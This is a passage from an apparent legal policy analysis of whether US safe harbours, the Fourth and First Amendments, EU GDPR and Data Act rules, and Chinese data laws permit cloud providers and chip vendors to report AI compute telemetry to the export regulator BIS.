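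Supporters of the immunity argued that companies had trusted written assurances during an emergency and would hesitate next time if the courts punished them for it. Opponents answered that a company's refusal is one of the few checks on secret surveillance, and that retroactive immunity gives companies less reason to refuse. Both arguments apply to compute data. But a company can't count on a retroactive law when it decides whether to share data, and this one came only after two and a half years of litigation.

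The certificate itself could be useful to a cloud provider that was sued for helping with a classified smuggling investigation. The provider might otherwise be unable to prove that it had acted on a valid request, and a certificate would let it end the lawsuit without revealing the investigation.

### Orders under the Defense Production Act

Section 707 gives immunity for acts that result "directly or indirectly" from obeying an order, and courts have had to decide what counts as an order.

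Courts have sometimes protected companies that complied with informal government requests. During the Vietnam War, the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas delivered about 90 jets late to Eastern Air Lines because it gave priority to military work. A jury awarded Eastern about $25 million, but the Fifth Circuit overturned the verdict in 1976. The government had often asked for priority informally, and the court held that such requests could excuse the delays because the government had formal power to require priority. In *Lopez*, by contrast, no law gave the agents power to obtain the records merely by asking.

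A company takes a greater legal risk when the government encourages it to act but doesn't order it to. In April 2020, President Trump told the Secretary of Agriculture to use the Act to keep meat plants open during the pandemic. When families of workers who died of COVID-19 sued Tyson Foods, the company argued that it had been following federal directions. Two appeals courts rejected that argument, in part because the government had never ordered Tyson to do anything under the Act. Those rulings decided only whether the cases belonged in federal court, but a cloud provider that answered a letter "encouraging" cooperation would have the same difficulty showing that it had acted under federal direction.

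Section 707 also doesn't entitle companies to reimbursement for money they pay to settle claims. After the *Hercules* ruling, a chemical company that had made the herbicide Agent Orange for the military had to absorb the nearly $19 million it had itself paid towards a settlement with veterans.

### Which features suit compute data

| | Bank reports | Child-abuse reports | 2008 telephone immunity | Defense Production Act, section 707 |
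|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A suspicious transaction or possible violation of law | Actual knowledge of apparent abuse | A certificate from the Attorney General | A rule or order under the Act |
| Mental state required | None in the First and Second Circuits; good-faith suspicion in the Eleventh | No malice, intentional misconduct or unrelated purpose; no recklessness about physical injury | None, if the certificate stands | None stated, but the company must be complying |
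| Scope | Private claims, including contract claims, but not government action | Civil claims and criminal charges | Civil lawsuits over help to intelligence agencies | Damages and penalties |
| Secrecy | The bank may not tell the customer | No express ban on telling the user | The court can review evidence in private | None |
| Remedy for a person wrongly reported | Usually none against the bank; the government can punish false reports | A lawsuit if one of the exceptions applies | A claim against the government, which failed in practice | None against the company for obeying the order |

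The banking and child-abuse laws both apply to reports of suspected crimes. That approach fits the smuggled chips in the running example, because the vendor would be reporting a possible export violation. But the training run is legal, so even the First Circuit's broad immunity for reports of possible violations would not cover a report about it.

Banks' cash reports are a closer match. A bank must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 whether or not it suspects anything, so filing a report does not imply wrongdoing. Financial institutions filed 20.5 million of these reports in fiscal 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal. Congress could require a cloud provider to report any customer that passes a set number of chip-hours, which the provider can count as exactly as a bank counts cash. It cannot count training operations as exactly, because it has to estimate utilisation.

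Absolute immunity fits cloud providers less well than banks, which seldom compete with the people they report. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to AI developers and also build their own AI models, so a provider could gain from a false report that delayed a rival's training run. A malice exception like the one in the child-abuse law would deal with the worst cases, but customers would then try to prove malice, and providers would have to hand over internal emails.

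To match the child-abuse law, Congress added an exception to the Stored Communications Act that allows providers to disclose customer records and contents in connection with child-abuse reports. A compute law could add a similar exception for a short list of records, but not for contents.

The First Circuit supported broad immunity partly because it reasoned that the authorities filter out bad reports before they harm anyone. That filtering requires enough staff to read the reports. Egan and Heim note that the 2024 federal budget gave FinCEN $229 million, including money for 350 staff, whereas the Congressional Budget Office expected the Chip Security Act to add work for 10 people. BIS would at least have fewer companies to deal with, since there are far fewer companies renting out AI chips by the thousand than banks. Even among banks, the ten largest filers sent about 45% of all suspicious-activity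 reports in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025).

Banks also report under an international system that has no equivalent for compute. Most countries require their own banks to report suspicious transactions, under standards set by the intergovernmental Financial Action Task Force, and 166 national reporting agencies exchange intelligence. A US immunity would protect a cloud provider in US courts, but a customer's employees in Germany could still bring a privacy claim there.

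## What limits does the US Constitution set?

A safe harbour is a statute, so it can't override the Constitution. Congress can stop customers from suing a company that shares their data, but it can't authorise a search that the Fourth Amendment forbids. The Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". Police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant, which a judge may issue only if there is probable cause to expect they will find it.

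A company that hands over data rarely has to pay damages for a constitutional violation. In *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to let people claim damages from private companies that violate the Constitution while working for the federal government. Courts may instead bar prosecutors from using the evidence, though they often allow it if investigators reasonably relied on a warrant or a statute. A provider or customer can also ask a court to block a reporting rule. Blocking the rule would remove the legal duty that companies were relying on.

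The customer in the running example may have no Fourth Amendment rights, because it is foreign. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by US agents. The diverted chips are also foreign-owned and located abroad. The rental records are in the United States, where the law on foreigners' data is less settled. But a general reporting rule could also reach American customers, and a US cloud provider has its own constitutional rights.

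Lu concludes that the government can probably require providers to report objective figures such as chip-hours, but would face serious challenges if it made them read encrypted data or judge what a model could do. Most of this analysis holds up, although the Supreme Court has since made one part less certain.

### When a company searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government. A provider that searches a customer's files for its own reasons and passes what it finds to BIS may violate the Stored Communications Act, but it does not violate the Constitution, because the search is private.

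Most of the relevant cases involve scans for child sexual abuse material. In *United States v. William Miller* (Judge Murphy, 2020), Google's automatic scan of Gmail attachments had matched two files with known images, and the Sixth Circuit held that Google was not acting for the government. Google had its own business reason to scan, because users would leave if they associated its products with abuse. A statute required Google to report what it found but, as Lu explains, did not require it to scan.

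Appeals courts use different tests to decide when a company becomes a government agent. The Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the government or serve its own purposes. The First Circuit also weighs how much control the government had. In the Sixth and Eighth Circuits, a company is an agent if it performs a public function, if the government compels the search, or if the two cooperate closely enough.

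A provider with mixed motives could therefore be a government agent in one part of the country and not in another. Courts have so far required little proof of a business motive. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), the Seventh Circuit accepted Facebook's bare statement that it had one.

A provider counts chip-hours for its own purpose, billing customers. It would have more trouble showing a purpose of its own if it started measuring utilisation only because a regulator wanted the figure. Lu thinks the 2024 cloud-reporting proposal would not have made providers government agents, because it covered only training runs they knew about. A duty to look for suspicious runs would be riskier, since the leading providers have given no public sign that they inspect customers' models for their own purposes.

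A safe harbour could help turn a private search into a government one. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed railways to give certain drug and alcohol tests but did not require them. The Supreme Court still treated the tests as government searches, partly because the rules overrode conflicting state laws and union contracts and gave the government a right to the results. The Court upheld the tests as a reasonable safety measure.

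A compute law that overrode customers' contracts, encouraged new monitoring and asked for the results would closely resemble the railway rules. A law that protected reports of data providers already collect would be easier to defend under the Constitution. A government order is a provider's best defence against a customer's lawsuit, but it is also the customer's best evidence that the government is responsible for the search.

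The government can't necessarily avoid the Fourth Amendment by having companies report to a private body. In *United States v. Ackerman*, Gorsuch (2016), then an appeals judge, treated the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as a government actor. AOL's filter had flagged one file, but the center went beyond AOL's search by opening the email and all four attachments, according to Courthouse News. Courts might treat a clearinghouse that Congress set up to receive compute reports the same way.

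Courts disagree about whether the police may open a file without a warrant when only a company's software has examined it. The Sixth Circuit allowed it in the Gmail case because nobody disputed that Google's matching was almost perfectly accurate, so the detective was virtually certain to learn nothing new. The Ninth Circuit required a warrant in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), and the Second Circuit did the same in *United States v. Maher* (2024).

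The Fourth Circuit did the same in March 2026 in *United States of America v. Nico Aaron Lowers* (Thacker, 2026). Google had reported 156 files, of which its staff had opened only 31. A detective then opened at least three of the others without a warrant. The trial judge thought the detective could reasonably rely on the statute requiring Google's report. The appeals court held the search unconstitutional and upheld the conviction only because the search was too weakly connected to the evidence police found months later.

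A workload classifier is much less reliable than Google's image matching. In the earlier example with a 3% error rate, about three-quarters of the flags were false. Even under the Sixth Circuit's rule, BIS couldn't treat such a flag as permission to open the customer's model. The Second Circuit said an automated match might justify a warrant, but a criminal search warrant requires probable cause, and a large training run is not a crime.

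### Usage records and the third-party doctrine

If the government compels a provider to hand over records, the government is clearly involved, so the dispute is over whether the customer had a reasonable expectation of privacy in them. Under the third-party doctrine, people usually lose that expectation when they voluntarily give information to a business. The Supreme Court applied this rule to bank records in another case called *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Lu reasons that records of compute purchases and usage are similar, because providers use them for routine business.

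But phone companies also had business reasons for keeping the phone-location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), and the Supreme Court still held that obtaining seven days of a suspect's records was a search. The records revealed far more than a list of dialled numbers, and people could hardly avoid creating them because they need phones to take part in modern life.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, holding on 29 June 2026 that obtaining Okello Chatrie's location from Google was a search. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police got a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 metres. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users and eventually named three, including Chatrie. Five justices joined the main opinion, and Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons. The Court left the appeals court to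 decide whether the warrant was valid.

The decision weakens several arguments the government might have used to defend compute reporting. The data on Chatrie covered only two hours, but the Court rejected the idea that the Fourth Amendment doesn't apply if the period is short enough. Chatrie had switched on Google's location feature, but the Court did not treat that as a real choice to share his movements. It also gave weight to how users treat the location record as their own, much like their emails or calendars.

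The Stanford law professor Orin Kerr, in *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, calls the ruling "an expansive pro-privacy opinion". The privacy-law blog TeachPrivacy (2026) goes further, suggesting that the third-party doctrine might no longer apply where sharing the data is an indispensable part of daily life. An AI company could argue that sharing data is indispensable to it too, because it can't operate without renting chips. In dissent, Justice Alito complained that the majority had given no way to tell whether it would protect other records, such as a person's Amazon purchases.

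Lu's conclusion about usage totals probably still holds. The Court distinguished the 1976 bank-records case and did not overrule it. A bill for 69 million chip-hours shows how much computing a company bought, as measured on the provider's own equipment, and does not reveal anyone's movements.

Other kinds of compute data are less certain:

- **Login addresses** can give a rough idea of where a customer's staff are. Several appeals courts have held that people have no expectation of privacy in an IP address, partly because the user chooses to connect. *Chatrie* weakens that reasoning, so a bulk demand for login histories would be more open to challenge than one for chip-hours.
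- **Power readings** can reveal what a machine is doing. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit held that a city utility was searching homes when it recorded their electricity use every 15 minutes. It found the search reasonable because the city was not looking for crimes, but warned that more frequent readings or easy police access could change the answer. A data centre gets less protection than a home, but the readings that separate training from inference are also far more frequent.
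- **Chip location** is less sensitive than a phone's, because nobody carries a data-centre GPU around. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), agents hid a tracking beeper in a can of ether before delivering it to the buyers. The Supreme Court held that delivering the can was not a search, but that tracking it inside a private home was. A location check that a vendor builds in before sale and that only identifies the country should be easier to defend.

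Gorsuch's separate opinion in *Chatrie* would also give some customers a property argument. He thought the location records belonged to Chatrie because Chatrie could edit them, delete them and exclude others from them. A company that owns its chips and views their readings through Fleet Intelligence might say the same of those readings, depending on its contract with Nvidia. A cloud tenant would have a weaker case because the provider owns the chips.

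Even if a court decides that collecting some of this data is a search, the government can still argue that it is reasonable, as Naperville did. Lawfare makes a similar point about the limited effect of the Supreme Court's ruling.

### Encryption and terms of service

Customers have much stronger protection for their models, code and training data. Lu argues that encryption strengthens it further, because encrypting a file is like locking a briefcase. A few trial courts have accepted similar comparisons.

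Kerr disagreed in a 2001 article, arguing that encryption can't create a reasonable expectation of privacy because it resembles writing in code or a foreign language, and the Fourth Amendment has not traditionally stopped the government from working out what a text means. His critics answer that people can learn a code or a language but can't realistically guess a modern encryption key, so encryption keeps people out the way a lock does.

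This disagreement matters less for cloud customers than it might seem, because the legal protection of their contents doesn't depend on encryption. The Sixth Circuit protected ordinary emails in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), and Thacker held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in files they keep in Google Drive. Kerr's argument would mainly help a government that already lawfully held an encrypted copy and wanted to decipher it. Encryption also doesn't hide chip-hours, so it wouldn't strengthen a customer's claim to keep them private.

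A provider might instead rely on its terms of service. Courts are divided on whether accepting such terms counts as consent to a search. In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a federal court in California held that a user had consented to Microsoft's scan of his OneDrive files by accepting its terms. In *Warshak*, the Sixth Circuit took a narrower view, holding that the provider's right to access emails did not end the customer's expectation of privacy. Thacker similarly held that Google's warning that it might analyse files for illegal content was not enough.

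The wording of the contract matters. In *United States v. DiTomasso* (2014), a federal court in New York distinguished a passing reference to law enforcement from a clear statement that the provider would actively help the police. A specific reporting clause in a cloud contract would therefore help here, as it does under the Stored Communications Act. But if the government required every provider to use that clause, a customer could argue that it had no real choice. Kerr has argued that terms of service should be irrelevant to consent, so his views don't consistently favour the government.

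### Bank reports and hotel registers

Lu's note focuses on customers' Fourth Amendment rights, but a company also has rights in its own business records. Three cases show how these rights could limit a standing duty to report compute data.

The case most favourable to the government is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). Banks objected to the Bank Secrecy Act, including its rule on reporting large domestic cash transactions. The Supreme Court upheld the rule because the information was limited and the government had a good reason to want it. The Court gave the government more room to require reports of money crossing the border. It did not decide whether the domestic rule violated customers' rights, since none of the customers who sued had claimed to have made such a transaction. Two of the six justices in the majority warned that much broader reporting would raise difficult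 constitutional questions.

Los Angeles required hotels to record details about their guests and show them to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because owners had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before complying. The owners had not challenged the duty to keep the records, and the Court said that police could use an administrative subpoena to inspect them.

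New York City went further, passing a law that required home-sharing platforms to hand over information every month about their hosts and bookings in the city. In *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019), a federal judge temporarily blocked the law before it took effect. The judge found that the platforms had their own privacy interest in the records, and that the city demanded too much information about too many people without any particular reason to suspect them. The city later settled with Airbnb and passed a narrower law.

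A compute rule could resemble any of these, depending on its design. If providers had to report only customers who passed a high number of chip-hours, the reports would be much like banks' cash reports, because they would cover few customers and give limited facts about each. A rule requiring a monthly file on every customer's usage would be more like New York's law. If BIS could inspect customer records on demand, the rule would have the same defect as the hotel ordinance, though Congress could probably fix it by letting providers go to court before they had to comply.

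The record of chips abroad under the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act would be broad, since it could cover every controlled chip. But those chips are exports, and *Shultz* supports wider reporting of transactions that cross the border. BIS might also argue that chip exporting is a "closely regulated" industry, in which inspectors don't need a warrant. The Supreme Court allowed warrantless inspections of vehicle junkyards in *New York v. Burger* (1987), but in *Patel* it said it had recognised only four such industries and refused to add hotels. Cloud computing inside the United States would be hard to add to that list, because the government has regulated it lightly.

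### Can the government make a provider speak?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising, the Supreme Court allowed states to require some disclosures in commercial speech. The information must be purely factual and uncontroversial, and the requirement must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

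Lu expects reports of names, payments, chip-hours and the dates of a training run to pass this test. A provider would probably gain little by objecting that *Zauderer* doesn't apply to a confidential report to BIS because the report isn't advertising. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), the Eighth Circuit rejected a lawyer's claim that a required tax form about clients' large cash payments was compelled speech.

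A provider would have a much better case against a reporting rule that made it say whether a model was dangerous. The 2024 cloud-reporting proposal would have required such a judgment. Lu argues that this judgment may not be "purely factual", so a court could apply a stricter test. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) supports this argument. The court held that California probably could not make online companies report on how their services might harm children, because the law forced them to give opinions on a disputed subject. Congress could avoid the problem by asking providers for the measurements and leaving the judgment to the regulator.

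Lu's most ambitious argument is that the government would also compel speech if it made providers write code to decrypt customers' data. Apple made this argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to bypass the security of an attacker's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the courts never settled the issue. Since the 1990s, courts have treated some computer code as speech, including encryption code that researchers publish to share ideas. Lu adds that cloud providers' encryption expresses their public commitment to privacy, and that making them defeat it would force them to contradict that commitment.

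The best reply to Lu's argument is that code written only to unlock a file instructs a machine and expresses no idea to anyone. Courts distinguish expressive code from functional code, and providers' encryption seems to be mostly functional. A company's promises about a product also don't turn every change to it into speech. If they did, the First Amendment would cover much ordinary product regulation. Lu's argument is therefore less secure than her conclusion about chip-hours.

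If a court did accept it, the government would have to show that the decryption rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. National security would qualify as a compelling interest, but a back door into every customer's data would be very hard to justify as narrowly tailored, especially if the government could learn what it needed from chip-hours and power readings without decrypting anything.

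## What do European and Chinese data laws allow?

A safe harbour passed by Congress would protect a company only from claims under US law, but large cloud providers and chip vendors also have customers, subsidiaries and data centres abroad. European law limits what they may tell a foreign government about individuals and, less strictly, about companies. Chinese law requires companies in China to get official approval before giving foreign enforcement agencies almost any data stored there.

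### When telemetry is personal data

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) protects "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A natural person is a human being, so the GDPR does not cover most telemetry about corporate customers.

| Data | Personal data? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company's 69 million chip-hours | No | The figure describes a company |
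| A log showing that a named administrator started the job | Yes | It records what one person did |
| The IP address from which an employee logged in | Usually | The cloud provider can match it to the employee's account |
| The public IP address of a server full of GPUs | Usually not | It identifies a machine that many people use |
| A sole trader's chip-hours | Yes | The business and the person are the same |

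It is less clear whether an IP address is personal data when the company holding it doesn't know whose it is. Patrick Breyer sued to stop German government websites from logging visitors' addresses. His address changed with each connection, so only his internet provider could tell who had used it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-582/14* (2016) held that such an address is personal data for a website operator that has legal means of getting the identifying details from the internet provider. Inside Privacy's *CJEU confirms dynamic IP addresses to be personal data* explains that the information needed to identify someone doesn't all have to be held by one party. A cloud provider rarely needs outside help to identify a user, because it keeps login addresses alongside account names.

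A company might replace the names with codes, which the GDPR calls pseudonymisation. After Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte with codes instead of names, and several people complained that the Board had not told them it would share their data. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as *EDPS v SRB*, that coded data is not always personal data for the recipient, because some recipients can't identify the people. But the Board still had to tell people about the transfer, since it could identify them when it collected the comments. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same words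 as the GDPR, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

A cloud provider that sent coded login records to BIS would therefore still have to notify the people concerned. The records might also remain personal data once BIS holds them, because BIS can subpoena the names from the provider, and *Breyer* suggests that having a legal means of identifying someone can be enough to make data personal.

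In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Data would no longer be personal for one company merely because another could identify the person. This change would help a chip vendor that receives coded readings more than a cloud provider that holds the names.

EU governments opposed the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on 21 October. It keeps the current definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position. On 19 November, with the package still before legislators, LDH published *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), a coalition's warning that the package would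 weaken privacy and create legal uncertainty. For now, companies must still use the existing definition.

### Taking one disclosure through the GDPR

Suppose the cloud provider in the running example serves its customer through an Irish subsidiary, and five of the customer's administrators work in Germany. The provider wants to report the training run, with the administrators' names and login addresses. The GDPR applies to the Irish subsidiary's activities even if the chips and logs are in Virginia. It would cover a US neocloud with no European office only if the neocloud offered services to people in the EU or monitored their behaviour there. A neocloud that sold only to companies might argue that it did neither.

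The provider must first establish whether it is a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, or a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf. A cloud provider is usually a processor for what its customers store and a controller for its own account and billing records. A processor must follow the customer's instructions unless EU or national law requires otherwise. If it decides on its own to send the customer's stored data to a regulator, it breaks those instructions and takes on a controller's responsibilities.

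A controller needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. Consent is the most useful exception under the US Stored Communications Act, but it is much less useful here. The customer can agree to reporting in its cloud contract, but it cannot consent for its five administrators, who must each be free to refuse and to withdraw consent later. The provider also can't claim that it needs the data to perform a contract, because that basis requires a contract with the person whose data it uses.

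A legal obligation is the firmest basis, but Article 6(3) of the GDPR requires it to come from EU law or the law of a member state. Neither the Chip Security Act nor a BIS subpoena would qualify. If foreign obligations counted, any government could override the GDPR by passing a law. The basis for tasks in the public interest has the same limit, and the one for vital interests mainly covers threats to someone's life.

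The remaining legal basis is legitimate interests, which requires the company to show that it needs to disclose the data for a genuine interest and that the person's rights do not outweigh that interest. According to the GDPR's preamble, a company can have a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes to a competent authority in individual cases. This helps a vendor that reports smuggled chips more than a provider that reports a lawful training run.

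In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice ruled that a private company can't use this basis to collect and store data in case law enforcement later asks for it, if doing so is unrelated to its own business. The provider can justify keeping login records because it needs them to secure accounts, but it would struggle to justify extra records about administrators that only a regulator wanted.

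Purpose limitation applies even to data that the provider holds lawfully. The provider collected the login records for security and billing, so reporting them to a regulator is a new purpose. The provider must check that this purpose is compatible with the original one, unless the administrators consent or a suitable EU or national law permits the new use. Relevant factors include how closely the purposes are related and what could happen to the people concerned. A report that could make an administrator a suspect is harder to justify than one that only names a technical contact.

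The provider must also tell the administrators about the new purpose beforehand, including who will receive the data and whether it will leave the EU. An exception applies if notice would seriously impair the purpose, but only for data that came from someone else, such as names supplied by the employer. It doesn't cover login addresses, which come from the administrators' own connections. EU and national laws can create further exceptions for matters such as criminal investigations, but a US secrecy rule cannot. If Congress copied the rule that forbids banks to tell customers about suspicious-activity reports, a provider might have to break either that rule or the GDPR.

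Data minimisation can avoid most of these problems. The provider may disclose only the personal data needed for its purpose, and BIS doesn't need the names of five administrators to learn that a company used 69 million chip-hours. A report giving only the company's name, the number and type of chips, and the total usage would normally contain no personal data, so the GDPR would not apply to it. The GDPR would apply if the report also had to include login addresses, which the Commerce Department wanted in its 2024 proposal.

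### Reporting to an EU regulator

A company can have a firmer legal basis for sharing data with a European regulator, because EU or national law can require the disclosure. That law must serve a public interest and be proportionate. The GDPR also does not count a public authority as a "recipient" if it gets the data for a particular inquiry under EU or national law, so the company's privacy notice doesn't have to list that authority, although it would have to list BIS.

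No such duty yet covers the training run, because the AI Act requires the developer to give notice. A cloud provider that told an EU regulator about the run would be doing so voluntarily, and would have to rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis if it named any individuals. Reporting suspected smuggling to a national customs or export-control authority would be easier to defend, and that authority could then contact BIS through official channels.

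### Reporting personal data to BIS

A company in the EU that wants to send personal data to BIS needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and a separate ground for sending the data outside the EU. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, calls this a two-step test. Its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2024) state that a request from a foreign authority satisfies neither step by itself.

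Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order for personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Without such an agreement, a company may still answer if it has another legal basis for disclosing the data and another ground for transferring it abroad. The European Data Protection Board applies the article to official requests from any foreign authority, including regulators. The company must meet the same requirements whether or not it would face a penalty for refusing.

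Under the EDPB's guidelines, companies can rely on legitimate interests to answer a foreign authority's request only in exceptional circumstances. In an earlier opinion on US law-enforcement requests, the EDPB concluded that people's rights outweighed a company's interest in avoiding penalties for refusing. Hogan Lovells' *EDPB clarifies assessment for disclosing EU data to foreign authorities* warns that a foreign legal obligation is no defence if a European regulator finds that a disclosure broke the GDPR. Courts don't have to follow the guidelines, but the regulators who wrote them also impose GDPR fines.

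The EDPB adopted the final version in June 2025 without changing its general approach. According to 2B Advice's *Article 48 GDPR* (2025), the final text says a processor must tell the controller about a foreign request unless the law forbids it. The text also covers requests that pass through a parent company. If BIS asks the US cloud provider for records and the provider asks its Irish subsidiary to send them, Article 48 does not apply to the subsidiary, but the rules on transfers do.

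Those rules leave few grounds for a transfer to BIS. The EU has approved transfers to US companies that join the Data Privacy Framework, but BIS can't join because it is not a company. Under the mutual legal assistance agreement between the EU and the United States, which covers criminal cases, US prosecutors could ask Irish authorities for records about smuggled chips, but not about a lawful training run. The EDPB says that where such an agreement exists, companies should generally refuse direct requests and refer the foreign authority to the agreement.

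Article 49 allows some transfers without these safeguards. One exception covers important reasons of public interest that EU or member-state law recognises. Keeping chips out of a foreign weapons programme would probably qualify, because the EU has its own export controls, but enforcing a purely American limit on AI chip sales might not. Another exception, for legal claims, would be more useful to a vendor defending itself against a BIS penalty than to one sending BIS a tip.

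The EDPB reads these exceptions narrowly and says they mainly suit occasional transfers. A report about one diverted shipment might qualify, but a monthly feed of login records almost certainly would not. As a last resort, Article 49 also allows transfers for a company's "compelling legitimate interests". These transfers cannot be repeated, and the company must inform its privacy regulator and the people concerned.

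### Company data held in the EU

A report without personal data may still fall under the European Union's *Data Act* (2023), which has applied since September 2025. Its Article 32, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Unlawful international governmental access and transfer of non-personal data*, requires cloud providers to take "all adequate technical, organisational and legal measures" to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU when that access would conflict with EU or national law. DATUREX's *Recital 101* shows that the drafters were responding to foreign laws that reach data stored in the EU.

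As under the GDPR, a foreign order is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement. Without one, a provider that would break EU or national law by obeying may hand over the data only if the foreign legal system requires orders to give reasons, be proportionate and be specific, for instance by identifying a suspect. The system must also let a court review the provider's objections and take account of the interests that EU or national law protects. The provider must then disclose as little as possible and normally tell the customer first, though law-enforcement needs can delay this notice.

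A BIS subpoena about one suspected smuggler might meet those conditions. A rule requiring monthly reports on every large customer would be less likely to meet them, because the reports would not depend on a specific suspicion.

Article 32 doesn't apply to the rented chips' usage records if the provider keeps them only in Virginia. If the records are in Ireland, it applies only if disclosing them would conflict with another European rule, such as trade-secret law. Article 32 clearly protects data such as a customer's stored model, but a provider could argue that it doesn't protect the provider's own meter readings. The article applies only to providers of data processing services, so it would not cover a vendor that just sold chips. Nvidia's monitoring service raises the same doubt here as under the Stored Communications Act.

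Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) describes how the Digital Omnibus would also change the Data Act. If the package passes, companies will need to check Article 32 again.

### European fines and damages

The maximum GDPR fine for violating the basic principles, people's rights or the transfer rules is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A group with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore be fined up to €4 billion. The maximums are halved for breaches of many other duties, including most of those that apply to processors. The Data Act lets each member state set its own penalties for breaches of Article 32, so there is no single EU maximum.

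Regulators have imposed large fines over international data transfers. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States, and TikTok €530 million in 2025, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data. Those cases involved millions of people, so a single report naming five administrators would probably lead to a much smaller fine.

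People can also claim compensation. In *Bindl v Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court awarded a German man €400 because a Commission website had caused his IP address to be sent to Meta in the United States without proper safeguards. If a provider sent BIS the login IP addresses of 50,000 people, they could claim €20 million at that rate.

### China's bars on disclosure

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. The law defines data as any record of information, so it covers chip-hours and serial numbers as well as names. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law contains a similar ban for personal information. Neither article makes an exception for a customer's consent or a foreign legal obligation.

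BIS investigates export violations and can impose penalties, so a Chinese authority would very probably treat it as a law-enforcement body. It is less clear whether Article 36 covers a voluntary tip. The article begins by describing how China handles foreign requests for data, so a company could argue that the ban applies only to answers to such requests. However, the wording of the ban contains no such limit, and a company with staff in China would take a considerable risk by relying on that argument.

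If a breach of Article 36 has serious consequences, the authorities can fine the company up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and can suspend its business or revoke its licence. Serious breaches of the personal information law can bring fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. The authorities can also fine employees under both laws.

The words "stored there" may not cover live signals. If a chip in Shenzhen sends its readings straight to a server in California, the vendor could argue that it never stored them in China. But China also requires a security assessment before a company exports important data, and officials have wide discretion over what counts as important.

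### The summons of Nvidia

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to sell in China within US export limits. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers to require tracking functions in exported chips. It also claimed that unnamed American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risks and supply documents.

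Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor, and the regulator published no technical evidence with its summons. Trade policy may have played a part, since the summons came about two weeks after Nvidia said it expected to resume H20 sales to China. In August, news agencies reported that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

The summons shows that a vendor can lose sales over location verification even before any law requires it. Chinese officials have treated the mere possibility of such checks as a reason to distrust the chips. A vendor that told BIS where its chips were in China would increase that distrust.

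Two amended laws that took effect in 2026 give China more ways to respond. Under the Cybersecurity Law, whose amendments have been in force since 1 January, authorities can freeze the assets of foreign organisations whose activities seriously harm China's cybersecurity. The earlier version allowed this only for harm to critical infrastructure. The amended Foreign Trade Law, in force since 1 March, expanded the government's powers to restrict trade with foreign companies that it considers a threat to China's interests. Both laws are broad enough for officials to try to use them against chip tracking, although neither was written for that purpose.

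A Chinese customer that lost its supply of chips after a vendor's report might also sue under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021. The law lets Chinese companies claim damages from anyone who implements or helps implement a foreign government's discriminatory restrictions against them. The customer would have to persuade a court that the US export controls were discriminatory restrictions.

### When US and foreign law conflict

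If one of the German administrators sued over a disclosure to BIS, a German court would apply the GDPR. Congress can't change that, even with a statute saying that nobody is liable "in any court". At most, the court or a privacy regulator might treat pressure from the US government as a reason for leniency. A company with no assets or staff in Europe could perhaps ignore the judgment, but the largest cloud providers could not, because they have data centres and billions of euros in revenue there.

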